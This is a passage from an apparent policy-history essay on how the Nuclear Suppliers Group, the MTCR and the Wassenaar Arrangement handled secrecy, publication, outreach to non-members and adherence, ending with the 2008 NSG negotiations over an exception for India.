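The reformers also tend to treat the complaints as misunderstandings. Reitmann lists the belief that the guidelines favour members among the "common misperceptions" about the NSG, and Brockmann and colleagues suggest that the MTCR's secrecy might be a problem of public relations more than of transparency. That may be true for some governments, but Egypt's objection to making nuclear cooperation depend on an additional protocol does not come from a misunderstanding. Egypt had no vote on that condition, and publishing every NSG agenda and national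 statement would only show its officials which members wanted the condition and why.

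## What the groups kept secret and what they published

The NSG began in secret. In August 1974, three months after India's nuclear test, advisers to Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, proposed bringing nuclear exporters together in either a large, well-publicised conference or a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. Kissinger chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach agreement, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection of American records with commentary.

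France was the hardest country to bring in. It was a major nuclear exporter but had refused to sign the NPT, and American officials expected West Germany and Japan to stay away if France did. In talks with the Americans in early 1975, French officials said they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves". They did not want to be accused of helping suppliers "gang up" on states outside the NPT, or even on some inside it. They also worried that the other suppliers would isolate France at the meeting and make it look like a renegade.

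France set three conditions: the suppliers would decide only by consensus, their decisions would not affect contracts France had already signed, and their meetings would be confidential. Kissinger accepted all three in a letter to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, shortly before the suppliers first met in London on 25 April 1975. The NSG's consensus rule and closed meetings go back to these assurances. France presumably wanted confidentiality in part to avoid looking like a member of a cartel, but the closed meetings soon gave outsiders a reason to call the group a cartel.

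### The London talks

Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, reconstructs the talks from British government files. By November 1975 the seven suppliers had agreed on a trigger list and a set of guidelines. A buyer had to promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, accept IAEA inspection of them and guard them against theft. It also needed the supplier's consent before using a supplied plant to enrich uranium above 20%. The suppliers published none of this until February 1978, so for about two years a buyer might face terms it could not read.

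The files partly support the critics' complaint of military inequality. In the summer of 1975, British officials wrote that the guidelines should be acceptable to all participants, should not affect Britain's status as a nuclear-weapon state, and should not burden British industry unnecessarily. The guidelines of the 1970s applied only to exports to states without nuclear weapons. Stewart attributes this to the nuclear powers' wish to protect their own interests.

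The files contain less evidence for the economists' version of the cartel charge. French officials told the British that they would harmonise rules only to avoid "distortions between the supplier countries caused by a desire to gain commercial advantage". The suppliers did want to stop competing with one another, but they were worried about competition over how little inspection a buyer would have to accept. Neither Stewart nor the National Security Archive reports any discussion of prices or of dividing up customers.

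News of the talks soon leaked. In October 1975 the *Financial Times* published an article from Washington on the state of the negotiations, and a British official complained to the Americans that the article could be particularly damaging to French cooperation. Similar leaks left the suppliers in an awkward position, because outsiders now knew that a group of exporters was meeting and roughly what it was discussing, but could not check what it had decided.

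In November 1975 the suppliers discussed inviting developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. They invited more industrialised states instead. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland joined from the West, and Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland joined from the Soviet bloc. This brought the group to 15 members, none of them from the developing world.

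### Why the suppliers published

Companies needed to know the rules to follow them. Officials recognised this as early as 1975, and Stewart gives it as a main reason for publishing the guidelines. But a government could have informed its own exporters through national regulations. The suppliers had a stronger reason to publish internationally, because they wanted to blunt the criticism that the leaks had provoked. American officials also worried that new members would want to renegotiate the guidelines unless the group published them first.

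Even so, the suppliers took a long time. In November 1976 they agreed to wait until after their next meeting, due in March 1977, according to the archive's summary of the U.S. Embassy London's *London Nuclear Suppliers’ Meeting, November 11* (1976). After Jimmy Carter became president, his administration asked to postpone the meeting to late April. The 15 governments then discussed full-scope safeguards, sanctions and enlargement, among other subjects, according to the summary of the State Department's *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting, April 28-29, 1977* (1977).

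On 20 and 21 September 1977, the 15 governments finally decided to publish their guidelines. The State Department had been reluctant, partly because the guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards, but according to the National Security Archive, it cared more about dispelling Third World concerns about a "secret cartel". The governments sent the guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February 1978 as information circular INFCIRC/254. The NSG still publishes its rules under that number.

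The circular set out what the suppliers had agreed but left out their disagreements. In mid-1975, British officials had counted four of the seven original suppliers in favour of full-scope safeguards, which would require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities, and two more that would accept them if France did. A buyer reading the guidelines in 1978 could see that they did not include this requirement, but not that most of the group's founders had wanted it.

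### The pause from 1978 to 1991

The September 1977 meeting was the last full one for more than 13 years. A working group met once more, in May and June 1978, to discuss what should happen when several suppliers' conditions applied to the same item.

The cartel image was one reason for the pause. In May 1978 French officials told the British that they would not block another meeting if the others wanted one, but that it would revive non-members' feeling that the suppliers were ganging up on them, and that even the communiqué would be a problem. By late June France had decided to oppose further meetings, mainly because it expected objections from developing countries, which might suspect the suppliers of planning to change the published guidelines. Stewart's text dates this decision to June 1977, but 1978 is more likely, because the guidelines were not yet public in June 1977 and related British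 papers that he cites date from mid-1978.

Publication may have made it easier for the group to stop its work. Joseph Nye, the senior official for non-proliferation under Carter, warned the British in September 1977 that pressing for publication and enlargement could let France argue that the group had finished its work. French officials were already saying that the group had "fully achieved" its objectives.

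Stewart puts more weight on France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards. Because France had stayed out of the NPT, it saw the safeguards as a way to impose the treaty's obligations on states that had not accepted them. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to require the safeguards, but under the consensus rule they could not do so without France, so another meeting was unlikely to settle the main issue.

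American priorities had also changed. Carter was most concerned about reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. His administration started an international study of nuclear fuel cycles outside the NSG and wanted to see its results before the suppliers met again. Nye later told Stewart that the study had put off the full-scope question indefinitely. The Americans also persuaded France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, which gave them less reason to press France on anything else. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted the meetings to continue.

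The way the pause ended suggests that Stewart is right about the order of importance. When the suppliers met again in The Hague in March 1991, some were still anxious not to look like a cartel. But the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme had given them an urgent reason to meet, and France had signalled that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards. It joined the NPT in August 1992. The cartel image had helped France avoid meetings when it had other reasons to stay away, but it did not stop the suppliers from meeting once those reasons had gone.

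### What the pause cost

While the group was inactive, Pakistan was buying parts for a uranium enrichment plant, many of them dual-use items that the 1978 guidelines did not cover. By 1976, British officials knew that Pakistan might be looking for inverters to run gas centrifuges. A. Q. Khan, who had brought centrifuge designs from Europe, was buying widely through European suppliers by 1977, and Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

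Britain decided to control inverters in the autumn of 1978. An official at the Department of Trade agreed reluctantly, because he doubted that the controls would work and feared they would harm ordinary trade. British diplomats then approached five countries they knew made inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland) and six more that might. They had to make their case to each government separately.

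They had reasons for this unrelated to the cartel image. The Soviet Union was in the NSG, and British officials feared it would exploit the matter to draw Pakistan closer to Moscow. France also preferred informal approaches to formal ones made through the group.

Worry about the NSG's reputation helped to shape a later decision. In 1981 Britain proposed multilateral controls on centrifuge components, but it took the proposal to the Zangger Committee, a separate body of suppliers that had been interpreting the NPT's rule on nuclear exports since 1971. British officials argued that the committee had more members than the NSG, drew its authority from the treaty and was less open to criticism from developing countries as a discriminatory club. Stewart thinks they may also have wanted to put pressure on Switzerland. The problem was largely one of dual-use goods, but the committee could deal only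 with items specially designed for nuclear use, so the resulting measures were limited.

Stewart believes that regular NSG meetings would probably have produced more systematic controls. Instead, the items controlled varied widely from one government to another. The argument for regular meetings is weaker for Pakistan's first purchases than for its later ones, because the NSG was still meeting in 1976 and 1977, when Britain already had some of the information, and its members never seriously discussed controlling dual-use goods. Even a group that had kept meeting might have agreed a list too late to stop the first centrifuges, but it would have had the whole of the 1980s to make buying harder for Pakistan and Iraq.

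### From published rules to a public account

The suppliers agreed on the missing dual-use rules at Warsaw in April 1992, along with the full-scope condition. They also issued a public statement, the first from any NSG meeting. British officials thought the new condition mattered perhaps mainly because it was "a common public commitment". Because it was public, outsiders and other members could judge a supplier against it. Two years later, members were already questioning whether Russia's nuclear trade with India met its commitments.

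The next push came from the NPT's parties, who called at their 1995 conference for transparency in nuclear export controls, through dialogue and cooperation among all interested parties to the treaty. The NSG set up a working group on transparency in April 1996. In September 1997, 19 years after its guidelines became public, it published its first full account of itself, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (1997), also known as INFCIRC/539.

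The 1997 paper answered the cartel charge more directly than the current edition does. It denied that the NSG could limit supply and also ruled out "the coordination of marketing arrangements", a phrase missing from the 2026 text. It argued that the group's growing and diverse membership showed it was not "a closed shop". It also pointed out that most of the 34 members had not helped draft the 1978 guidelines and had accepted them later. That was true, but joining had given those members a vote on future changes, which the critics lacked.

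A chart in the paper also showed that members had approved 99.34% of applications for nuclear export licences between 1993 and 1996 and refused 0.66%, or about one in 150. The figures covered 31 of the 34 members. Publishing them was useful because it gave outsiders some idea of the scale of refusals without exposing any single case. But the chart did not give the number of applications or separate members from non-members as buyers, so a low overall rate could hide a high one for a few countries. The rate also could not include buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

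The 2026 edition, an IAEA circular, repeats that refusals are rare, but its text gives no rate. Other small changes also make it less candid than the 1997 paper. In 1997 the NSG acknowledged concern about "the lack of transparency", whereas the 2026 edition refers to "a perceived lack of transparency". The 1997 paper named Iraq as the state that had evaded the old controls, but the 2026 edition refers only to "one state party to the NPT". The 2026 edition does describe the group's committees and outreach more fully. It also defends confidential meetings, which the 1997 paper did not do.

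The NSG's working group on transparency also recommended seminars for outsiders and produced a website, which opened on 13 May 2002. The MTCR launched its own site the same year. Before then, official information about the groups was often available only to people who knew which circular to ask for.

### What each group publishes now

All three groups publish their basic rules and control lists. They differ more in how much of their advice and procedures they publish, and the MTCR publishes the least. The MTCR entries below describe what Brockmann and colleagues found in December 2022.

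| | NSG | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Public, through the IAEA and the group's website | Public | Public, in the founding text |
| Control lists | Public, with explanations of changes | Public, with a handbook by the US government | Public |
| Good-practice papers | Public | Confidential | Public |
| Meeting records | Confidential; the group announces decisions afterwards | Confidential | Confidential; the chair issues an annual statement |
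| Denial notices | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential; a blank template is public |
| Admission decisions | Factors public; discussion of applicants confidential | No formal list of criteria; discussion of applicants confidential | Discussion of applicants confidential |
| Rules of procedure | Main rules public, in the IAEA circular | No public rules; the compendium of decisions is confidential | Main rules public, in the founding text |

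The MTCR's compendium, the least familiar of the confidential documents, contains the decisions that members have taken by consensus at their plenaries and other policy meetings. The French foreign ministry keeps it, and members use it as their rules of procedure. The MTCR has no public rules of procedure or founding charter, so a government that wants to join can read the guidelines it would have to apply but not the rules under which it would take part.

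One member, the United States, makes up for some of this by writing a handbook that describes every item on the MTCR's control list. The MTCR publishes the handbook on its website in several languages, although it is not an official MTCR document. A customs officer in a non-member state can therefore get a clear account of what a controlled rocket part is, but no advice from the MTCR itself on how to run a licensing system. Wassenaar, by contrast, has published guidance on catch-all controls, company compliance programmes, and electronic or in-person transfers of technology.

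### Statements that members could not agree

The groups need consensus to issue public statements as well as to make decisions. This became a serious obstacle after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because both countries belong to all three groups. According to Brockmann's review of 2022, *The multilateral export control regimes*, neither the NSG nor the MTCR could agree on a public statement after its plenary that year. The NSG held its plenary in Warsaw, where it had issued its first public statement 30 years earlier.

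The NSG still published some documents. At the same meeting, its members completed a revision of INFCIRC/539 and agreed two small changes to the dual-use list, and the IAEA published the revision and the changes in July. Members could still agree on technical facts and on a description of the group, but not on a joint account of the year. The war probably caused that failure, which does not show that members had become more secretive.

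Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes* that it happened again in 2023. The incoming Brazilian chair of the NSG had to set out her plans on the group's website instead. By 2025 the NSG was again publishing a text about its plenary in its own name.

Chairs can avoid the consensus rule by writing on their own authority. In December 2022 the Swiss chair of the MTCR published a report on the plenary after the members had failed to agree on a joint account. Wassenaar's annual statement routinely comes from the chair and does not need every member's approval, so it appeared in 2022 as usual.

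Exporters can learn from these statements what has changed on a control list and why. In December 2025 the chair of the Wassenaar Arrangement reported that members had updated the entries for lasers, cameras and several other goods, and had removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems because these no longer had any military significance. The chair also said that members had "reviewed the progress of current membership applications", but did not name the applicants or describe any progress.

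The chair's statement also did not mention that members had failed to agree on several proposed additions to the list. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto blocked them, and that a growing number of states and the European Union have adopted controls on the items anyway. The statement covers what members agreed on, so outsiders tend to learn about disagreements from researchers or national laws.

### Where the word "secret" fits

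The London talks were secret until the press found out about them, and the guidelines stayed secret until 1978. The G7 countries also negotiated the MTCR in secret. The groups' lists and guidelines are now public, so the charge of secrecy is wrong if it refers to those documents.

The meetings and denial notices are more fairly called confidential than secret. Outsiders know that both exist and what they are for, but not what they contain. The NSG's history gives some support to the suppliers' argument that private meetings help them agree. Without the promise of confidentiality, France might have stayed away in 1975, and West Germany and Japan with it. Confidentiality later hid that France was blocking the stricter rule most of the others wanted. It protected a government that wanted weaker conditions for buyers, which critics of a suppliers' cartel would not expect.

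The secrecy of the MTCR's compendium is harder to defend, because rules for making decisions are neither intelligence nor commercial information. If some entries are sensitive, members could remove them and publish the rest. The NSG and Wassenaar already describe their main procedures in public without obvious harm.

Secrecy about applicants is a harder case. A government may want its rejection kept quiet, and members may speak more honestly about an applicant's weaknesses in private. But an applicant that does not know who objected, or why, cannot easily fix the problem. Much of what Brockmann and colleagues report about who opposed whom in the MTCR comes from American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also kept drafts of the 2008 India waiver secret while negotiating it.

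Most of what outsiders know about the NSG's early meetings comes from the archives of individual members. Britain has been reducing the delay before it releases government files from 30 years to 20, which allowed Stewart to study the meetings of the early 1990s. A French law of 2008 in effect closes files on nuclear matters indefinitely. A state that the NSG turns away in 2026 might therefore have to wait until the late 2040s to learn what British officials said about it, and might never learn what French officials said.

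## What outreach gives non-members

A non-member cannot attend a supplier group's meetings, but its officials can talk to the group's representatives. The chair leads this outreach in all three groups. According to the NSG's account of itself, which the IAEA circulated in 2026, the NSG chair responds to governments that show an interest, and members can also tell the chair to approach particular ones. MTCR members give each new chair a general mandate for the year. The chair draws up a programme, sometimes from members' suggestions, and reports on it at the end of the term. Wassenaar's members approve each bilateral visit at their plenary, and its Vienna secretariat keeps up contacts through the year.

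Chairs can explain a lot to non-members but promise them little. Brockmann and colleagues report that an MTCR chair may discuss membership during a visit but may not offer it. An NSG chair can explain how to write and update a national control list, and the host state can ask members for advice or help. Neither chair can reopen a refused licence.

### The NSG's seminars

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) held its first seminar for outsiders in Vienna on 7 and 8 October 1997, three weeks after it first published a full account of itself. That seminar and a second, in New York in April 1999, grew out of the NSG's working group on transparency. In 2004 the members agreed to hold more seminars and joint activities with outsiders, but the next seminar listed on the NSG's *Publications* page took place in 2009. After that, the page lists only side events at the NPT review conferences of 2015, 2022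 and 2026.

The 2009 seminar is a good example of what a non-member could learn. It was held over lunch at Hungary's mission to the United Nations in New York, and the NSG published the three talks, by Martin Zanathy, Goorevich and Laudi (2009), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group Transparency Seminar*. Györgyi Martin Zanathy, the Hungarian chair, presented an updated version of the group's account of itself. Richard Goorevich, an American who chaired its main policy committee, was more candid. He said a supplier should refuse a sale if it does not trust the buyer, whatever treaties the buyer has signed, and called this the only subjective element in the guidelines. He also said the group does not control radiological materials, which terrorists might use in a dirty bomb, because its mandate comes from Article III.2 of the NPT, which concerns nuclear weapons.

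Goorevich added that some members were considering changes to the guidelines after new discoveries about the Iranian and North Korean programmes. He mentioned "some very revolutionary ideas" for preventing the misuse of enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the published talk does not describe them. A government that hoped to buy such technology would have wanted those details. The audience learned that the guidelines might change, which is more than the suppliers told anyone in 1975, but it did not learn enough to comment on the changes.

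In June 2017 in Bern, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2017) approved revised guidance for outreach to individual governments, transit and trans-shipment countries, regional and international bodies, other supplier groups, and industry. Benno Laggner, the Swiss chair, wrote on the group's website that the guidance would allow "a differentiated outreach". Presumably, a busy port state would get a different briefing from a country planning its first reactor.

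The Cape Town seminar for African governments, held during the plenary week of July 2025, was an event of this kind. South Africa (2025), the only African member of the 50-year-old NSG, told the UN committee on Resolution 1540 that no such seminar had taken place on the continent before. It also announced a peer-to-peer exercise with Botswana in November and a regional workshop in December, both under Resolution 1540 rather than the NSG. A single seminar can introduce officials to a control list, but training them to use it takes longer, and other bodies do most of that training.

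### The MTCR's visits

The MTCR relies more on visits to capitals. Brockmann and colleagues counted at least 26 visits publicly reported by its chairs since 2012. Pakistan received five, Israel, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates three each, Indonesia and Mexico two each, and eight other countries one each. None was to China. The real total is probably higher, because the researchers found no public information for 2013/14.

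The number of visits varied widely from chair to chair. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which shared the post in 2015/16, made seven between them. Norway, New Zealand and Austria made one each, although the pandemic probably limited the last two. In 2018/19, when no member would take the chair, nobody made any visits. A non-member that had started a conversation with one chair could therefore have nobody to continue it with the next year.

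On a visit, the MTCR team meets the foreign ministry and the agencies that license exports and police the border. It explains the guidelines and the control list and discusses missile proliferation. Each team has representatives from four members, according to the MTCR's *Membership* page. This gives the host more than one country's view of the rules and lets the other members hear what the chair tells the host.

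In March 2022, about a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the MTCR's Russian chair visited Minsk without any other member. The programme was ordinary, with talks at the foreign ministry and a trip to a customs clearance centre, but Belarus heard about the MTCR's rules only from its closest ally. Some other meetings that year may also have taken place without notice to the members. Brockmann and colleagues worry that this could set a precedent for chairs to run outreach with less coordination. Such outreach could also leave a host unsure whether it had heard the group's position or one government's.

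The MTCR also holds technical outreach meetings, where experts from member states explain recent changes to the control list. It has held them irregularly, first in 2009 and then in 2014, 2016 and 2018, with between eight and more than 20 non-members present. These meetings are probably more useful to a licensing officer than a visit, because the list consists of engineering parameters that are hard to interpret without help.

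### Wassenaar's briefings and the dialogue with China

Wassenaar runs the most regular programme of the three, probably because it has permanent staff. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Outreach* page, 45 countries were outreach partners in mid-2026. A government that wants to take part registers its interest with the chair or secretariat. It can then attend two regular events in Vienna: a briefing on the results of each plenary, and a technical briefing on control-list changes, licensing and enforcement.

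Representatives of 31 countries, including some members, attended the technical briefing in June 2025. Experts from France, Japan, Britain and the United States explained the main list changes of the previous two years, and several non-members described their own controls. Non-members can use such a briefing to ask why members changed an entry, but it is too late for them to influence the changes because members have already adopted them.

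China has been in dialogue with Wassenaar for longer than most non-members. The two held five rounds of talks on control principles and good practice in the 2000s, the last in 2008, according to the *South China Morning Post* (2026). A diplomatic source in Vienna told the newspaper that China had since taken part in regular briefings but had never applied to join.

China has also copied parts of Wassenaar's list. In 2024 its justice ministry said that some of the dual-use items China controls, including drones, came from that list. The dialogue may have encouraged this, although China, a leading producer of drones, had its own reasons to control them. The dialogue did not persuade China that the arrangement was fair, as its 2022 complaints show.

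The diplomatic source also said that Wassenaar's members use outreach to encourage strong controls in non-member states, so that there is a "level playing field". If China did not control an item, a Japanese firm that was refused an export licence might lose the sale to a Chinese competitor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also used the phrase "level playing field" in its slides for the 2026 NPT review conference. Outreach therefore partly serves the members' own exporters, which gives members a commercial reason to care whether outsiders cooperate.

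### What adherents get

Adherence is the main thing the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) offer a state that cannot join or does not want to. In the NSG, adherence expressly confers no rights, and adherents receive little beyond news of changes to the guidelines and lists, which the group publishes anyway.

Such notices could still be useful. The NSG puts list changes on its website every year but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years, most recently in April 2026. A government that copied its list from the IAEA's version could be nearly three years behind. Members can choose whether to follow the website date or the IAEA date.

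Six states have declared adherence to the NSG guidelines. Two of them, India and Pakistan, did so within nine days of each other in May 2016, presumably because they wanted to become members.

The MTCR asks more of its adherents and gives them more. An adherent notifies the French foreign ministry in writing that it will control everything on the list according to the guidelines. It must also accept all later changes to the list and guidelines, without a vote on them. In return, it gets the technical meetings, the right to propose list changes, and the chance to meet the chair to hear about the plenary. If the members agree, it can also see presentations from their meetings of licensing and enforcement officials. Neither the NSG nor Wassenaar appears to let outsiders propose list changes.

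But states can get the most practical of these benefits without adhering. The technical meetings are also open to applicants and to governments considering adherence or membership. Eight non-members attended the 2018 meeting in Reykjavik, although only Estonia and Latvia had formally adhered by then.

Since 2022, Cyprus has become the MTCR's fourth formal adherent, after Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan. Israel, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia follow the rules less formally, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. China and Iraq said before 2014 that they would follow the guidelines, but had not sent the formal notice by 2022.

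The complaint that adherence is second-class membership looks fair in practice. Russia and South Africa pledged to follow the guidelines in the early 1990s and became members in 1995. But a government considering adherence today can see that none of the four formal adherents has become a member, although objections from existing members probably explain this better than adherence does.

Adherents cannot observe the members' meetings either. The MTCR has no observer category. The NSG has two permanent observers, the European Commission and the chair of the Zangger Committee, and neither represents an outside state.

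Of the 14 countries on the list of MTCR visits, only Kazakhstan has formally adhered to the regime's guidelines. It did so in 2018/19, the year without a chair, but chairs had visited it in 2015/16 and 2016/17, so outreach may have had a delayed effect. Pakistan has not adhered after five visits. Yet Pakistan, Israel, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, all on the list, have declared adherence to the NSG's guidelines, so they do not object to such declarations in principle.

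### Why control lists spread

The number of adherents is a poor measure of how far the groups' rules have spread. Brockmann and colleagues say Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates already apply the MTCR guidelines in their export controls, though none has formally adhered. Many more states have adopted versions of the EU's dual-use list. Tropepi told the 2026 NPT review conference that "many States" had brought their controls into line with the NSG's, but gave no number.

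Resolution 1540 explains some of this, because it obliged every state to have export controls. But it binds all states equally, so it cannot explain why some acted and others did not.

Foreign assistance may explain the difference. It is larger in scale than the groups' own outreach, for which the NSG has no general budget. At the 2009 seminar, the German diplomat Florian Laudi described the programmes that Germany's export-control office ran for the EU. Its staff assessed a country's needs, agreed a work plan, and helped with legislation, licensing, customs and advice to companies. The first pilot, in 2006 and 2007, covered seven countries, including Serbia, China and the United Arab Emirates. A second added Albania, Macedonia and Morocco. A longer project began in 2008, mainly with Georgia, Moldova, Tunisia, Malaysia and Thailand.

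Michel and Lehofer (2017) call the results of such programmes "rather mixed" in *Incentives of Europe for Non-Proliferation Outreach Activities*. Some countries that had received seminars and visits from the beginning were still considering whether to set up a control system, while others had built one. This admission is fairly damaging because the book came out of a meeting that the EU's own assistance programme had helped to organise. Michel and Lehofer also describe growing fatigue among donors and recipients, made worse by competition between the United States and the EU, which often offered similar activities and sometimes the same ones. The EU responded by redesigning its programme so that recipients helped to decide what assistance they needed.

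Michel and Lehofer identify the prospect of joining the EU as one strong incentive. A candidate must adopt EU law, including the dual-use regulation and its list. Serbia or Albania would therefore have to adopt the supplier groups' lists even without visits from the NSG or MTCR chairs. For other countries, Michel and Lehofer found the reasons for success or failure hard to identify.

Trade probably accounts for part of the rest. Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all depend heavily on shipping and re-exports, and their customers want to buy controlled goods. The NSG strengthened this incentive in 2005, when its members made effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for supplying nuclear items and a factor to consider for dual-use ones. A government that adopts the list can therefore improve its access to technology.

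The United Arab Emirates shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It took part in the EU's first pilot and later received three MTCR visits. By 2018 it was one of the few states outside the NSG with a comprehensive strategic trade law, including a catch-all control, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018). It declared adherence to the NSG's guidelines in 2022. Throughout this time it was also a major shipping hub and subject to Resolution 1540.

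On this evidence, visits and seminars have seldom persuaded a government to adopt controls it did not already have a reason to want. They seem more useful once a government has decided to legislate and its officials need to know what the list entries mean. The lists have also spread without matching declarations, which makes sense for non-members because a state that copies a list gets most of the trade benefit and can still decline the next amendment.

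### Whether outsiders have changed a rule

Outreach mainly gives outsiders information, one of the five things a group could give them. It sometimes also gives reasons, as when Wassenaar's experts explain a list change or when Goorevich explained the limits of the NSG's mandate. It does not give outsiders a review of refusals or an assured route to membership. Whether it gives them consultation before decisions is the hardest to judge, because members discuss proposals in private.

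The MTCR's adherents have the right to propose list changes, but there seems to be no public example of a change that an adherent proposed. In the NSG, the members' own companies have a more direct channel. By April 2024 the group had held four industry workshops, where firms nominated by member governments could discuss the conditions of supply with those governments.

The best evidence that outsiders have influenced a rule comes from the NPT's review conferences, where most of the governments present do not belong to the NSG. In 1990, a conference committee recommended full-scope safeguards and asked states to coordinate controls on items that Article III.2 does not mention, such as tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The NSG acted on both points in 1992 and says it did so "in response".

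This influence is real but only partly answers the critics. Supplier governments also took part in the conference, and the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme gave them a strong reason of their own to act. The committee was also asking for stricter conditions, which several NSG founders had wanted since 1975. When the NPT's parties asked for more transparency in 1995, they got seminars and a website, but the conditions of supply stayed the same. Requests for looser conditions, such as Egypt's on the additional protocol, have had no comparable success.

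Non-members can also influence a list by producing the goods it covers. When Wassenaar's members review an item, they consider whether buyers can get it from countries outside the arrangement, and they may narrow or remove an entry once the item is widely available. China now produces many of the advanced goods on the list, so its production may end up changing the list more than its five rounds of dialogue did.

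India persuaded the NSG to relax its full-scope safeguards condition through a nuclear deal with the United States, not through outreach.

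## The 2008 exception for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would try to reopen nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian ones to IAEA inspectors.

The main obstacle outside American law was the full-scope safeguards condition, which NSG members had applied since 1992. India could not meet it without letting inspectors into its weapons programme. It also could not claim the exemption for recognised nuclear powers, because the NPT gives that status only to states that exploded a device before 1967, and India's first test came in 1974. Suppliers had formed the NSG in response to that test, and the United States now wanted the group to exempt India.

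The request took three years to reach the NSG, largely because of Indian politics. In March 2006 Singh offered to put 14 of India's 22 existing or planned power reactors under safeguards. The other eight would stay closed to inspectors, along with two fast breeder reactors, which produce more weapons-usable material than they consume. The communist parties that kept Singh in office disliked closer ties with Washington, and the main opposition party said the deal would cripple India's weapons programme. Singh survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256 on 22 July 2008, according to *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*, by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigned against the deal. The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August, when Bush had less than six months left as president.

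In the Hyde Act of December 2006, the US Congress allowed nuclear trade with India but required the trade to stop if India tested another nuclear device, unless the president intervened. At the NSG, American negotiators asked for an exception without that condition.

### The August draft

The United States submitted its draft waiver to Germany, which chaired the NSG, on 6 August. The US and Indian governments had already been exchanging versions in late July, and India wanted to keep out any explicit link between nuclear testing and an end to trade, according to the *Indian Express* report *Before NSG, US gives India waiver draft* (2008).

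India's influence is visible in how the American drafts changed. The March 2006 draft would have let a member sell to India only while that member was satisfied that India was keeping all its commitments. The August 2008 draft only noted the commitments and allowed the sales. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, published the August draft in full in *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines* (2008), with a hostile commentary that quoted the 2006 passage.

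When the members met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland opened with a joint statement. They accepted that India needed energy, and said that they were not trying to prevent civil trade and that their main amendments rested on ideas already in Security Council resolutions, members' own laws and existing supply contracts. Siddharth Varadarajan, who was covering the negotiations for the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*, published the leaked text four days later in *NSG statement by the ‘Gang of Six’* (2008).

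New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, had given the American ambassador five conditions the day before the meeting, according to a diplomatic cable reproduced in Scoop's *WikiLeaks* (2008):

- All members should stop trading with India if it tested again.
- India should have to accept the wider inspections of an additional protocol before it could buy anything.
- Members should restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.
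- The NSG should review the exception regularly, perhaps every two years.
- India should have to return fuel and equipment if it ended its safeguards agreement.

Goff said he expected the United States to share these aims but suspected that France and Russia might put sales first. The ambassador thought domestic politics also mattered, because Goff's party was behind in the polls before an election and could not risk looking soft on nuclear weapons.

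Members proposed more than 50 amendments, and the meeting ended without a decision. The group's public account of it was one sentence long.

The hardest dispute was over testing. India had observed a voluntary moratorium since its 1998 tests but refused to let the NSG make it a condition. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, explained that if China, Pakistan or the United States resumed testing, India might want to test again to check weapon designs it had tried only once. Russia and France also opposed automatic termination because they did not want a committee to make such a large decision for them.

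### Three days in September

After two days of hard bargaining with India, the United States circulated a revised draft on 31 August. Under it, members would tell one another about their cooperation with India, and any member could ask for consultations if "circumstances" required it. *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Kimball 2008) called these changes cosmetic because paragraph 16 of the guidelines already provided for a special meeting after a nuclear test.

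On 2 September, two days before the NSG met again, Howard Berman, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released answers that the Bush administration had asked his committee to keep confidential. In them, the administration said that American promises of fuel would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. At the meeting, Ireland and New Zealand asked why the NSG should accept weaker conditions than Washington required for itself.

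The compromise came from Germany, whose officials had been urging India for about a month to set out its non-proliferation policies in a letter or declaration (Varadarajan, *Thirty words that saved the day*, 2008). The Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, did so on 5 September. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) repeated India's commitment to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing" and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. It also promised that India would not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology and would sign an additional protocol for its civil plants. Almost none of this was new, but many members had been looking for a reason to agree.

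The six objectors still wanted a link between these promises and the right to trade. India would not let the NSG attach the statement to its decision. Norway, the Netherlands and others suggested that the decision refer to the statement instead, and India accepted.

Most members had little part in the last stage. The United States lobbied individual governments in small groups and passed proposed wording to the Indian delegation, which accepted, changed or rejected it. According to Varadarajan's *Dateline Vienna* (2008), a delegate who had come out of the meeting told the reporter at 11 p.m. on 5 September that he did not really know what was happening inside. He said "Presidents and Ministers" were telephoning to get each country to agree.

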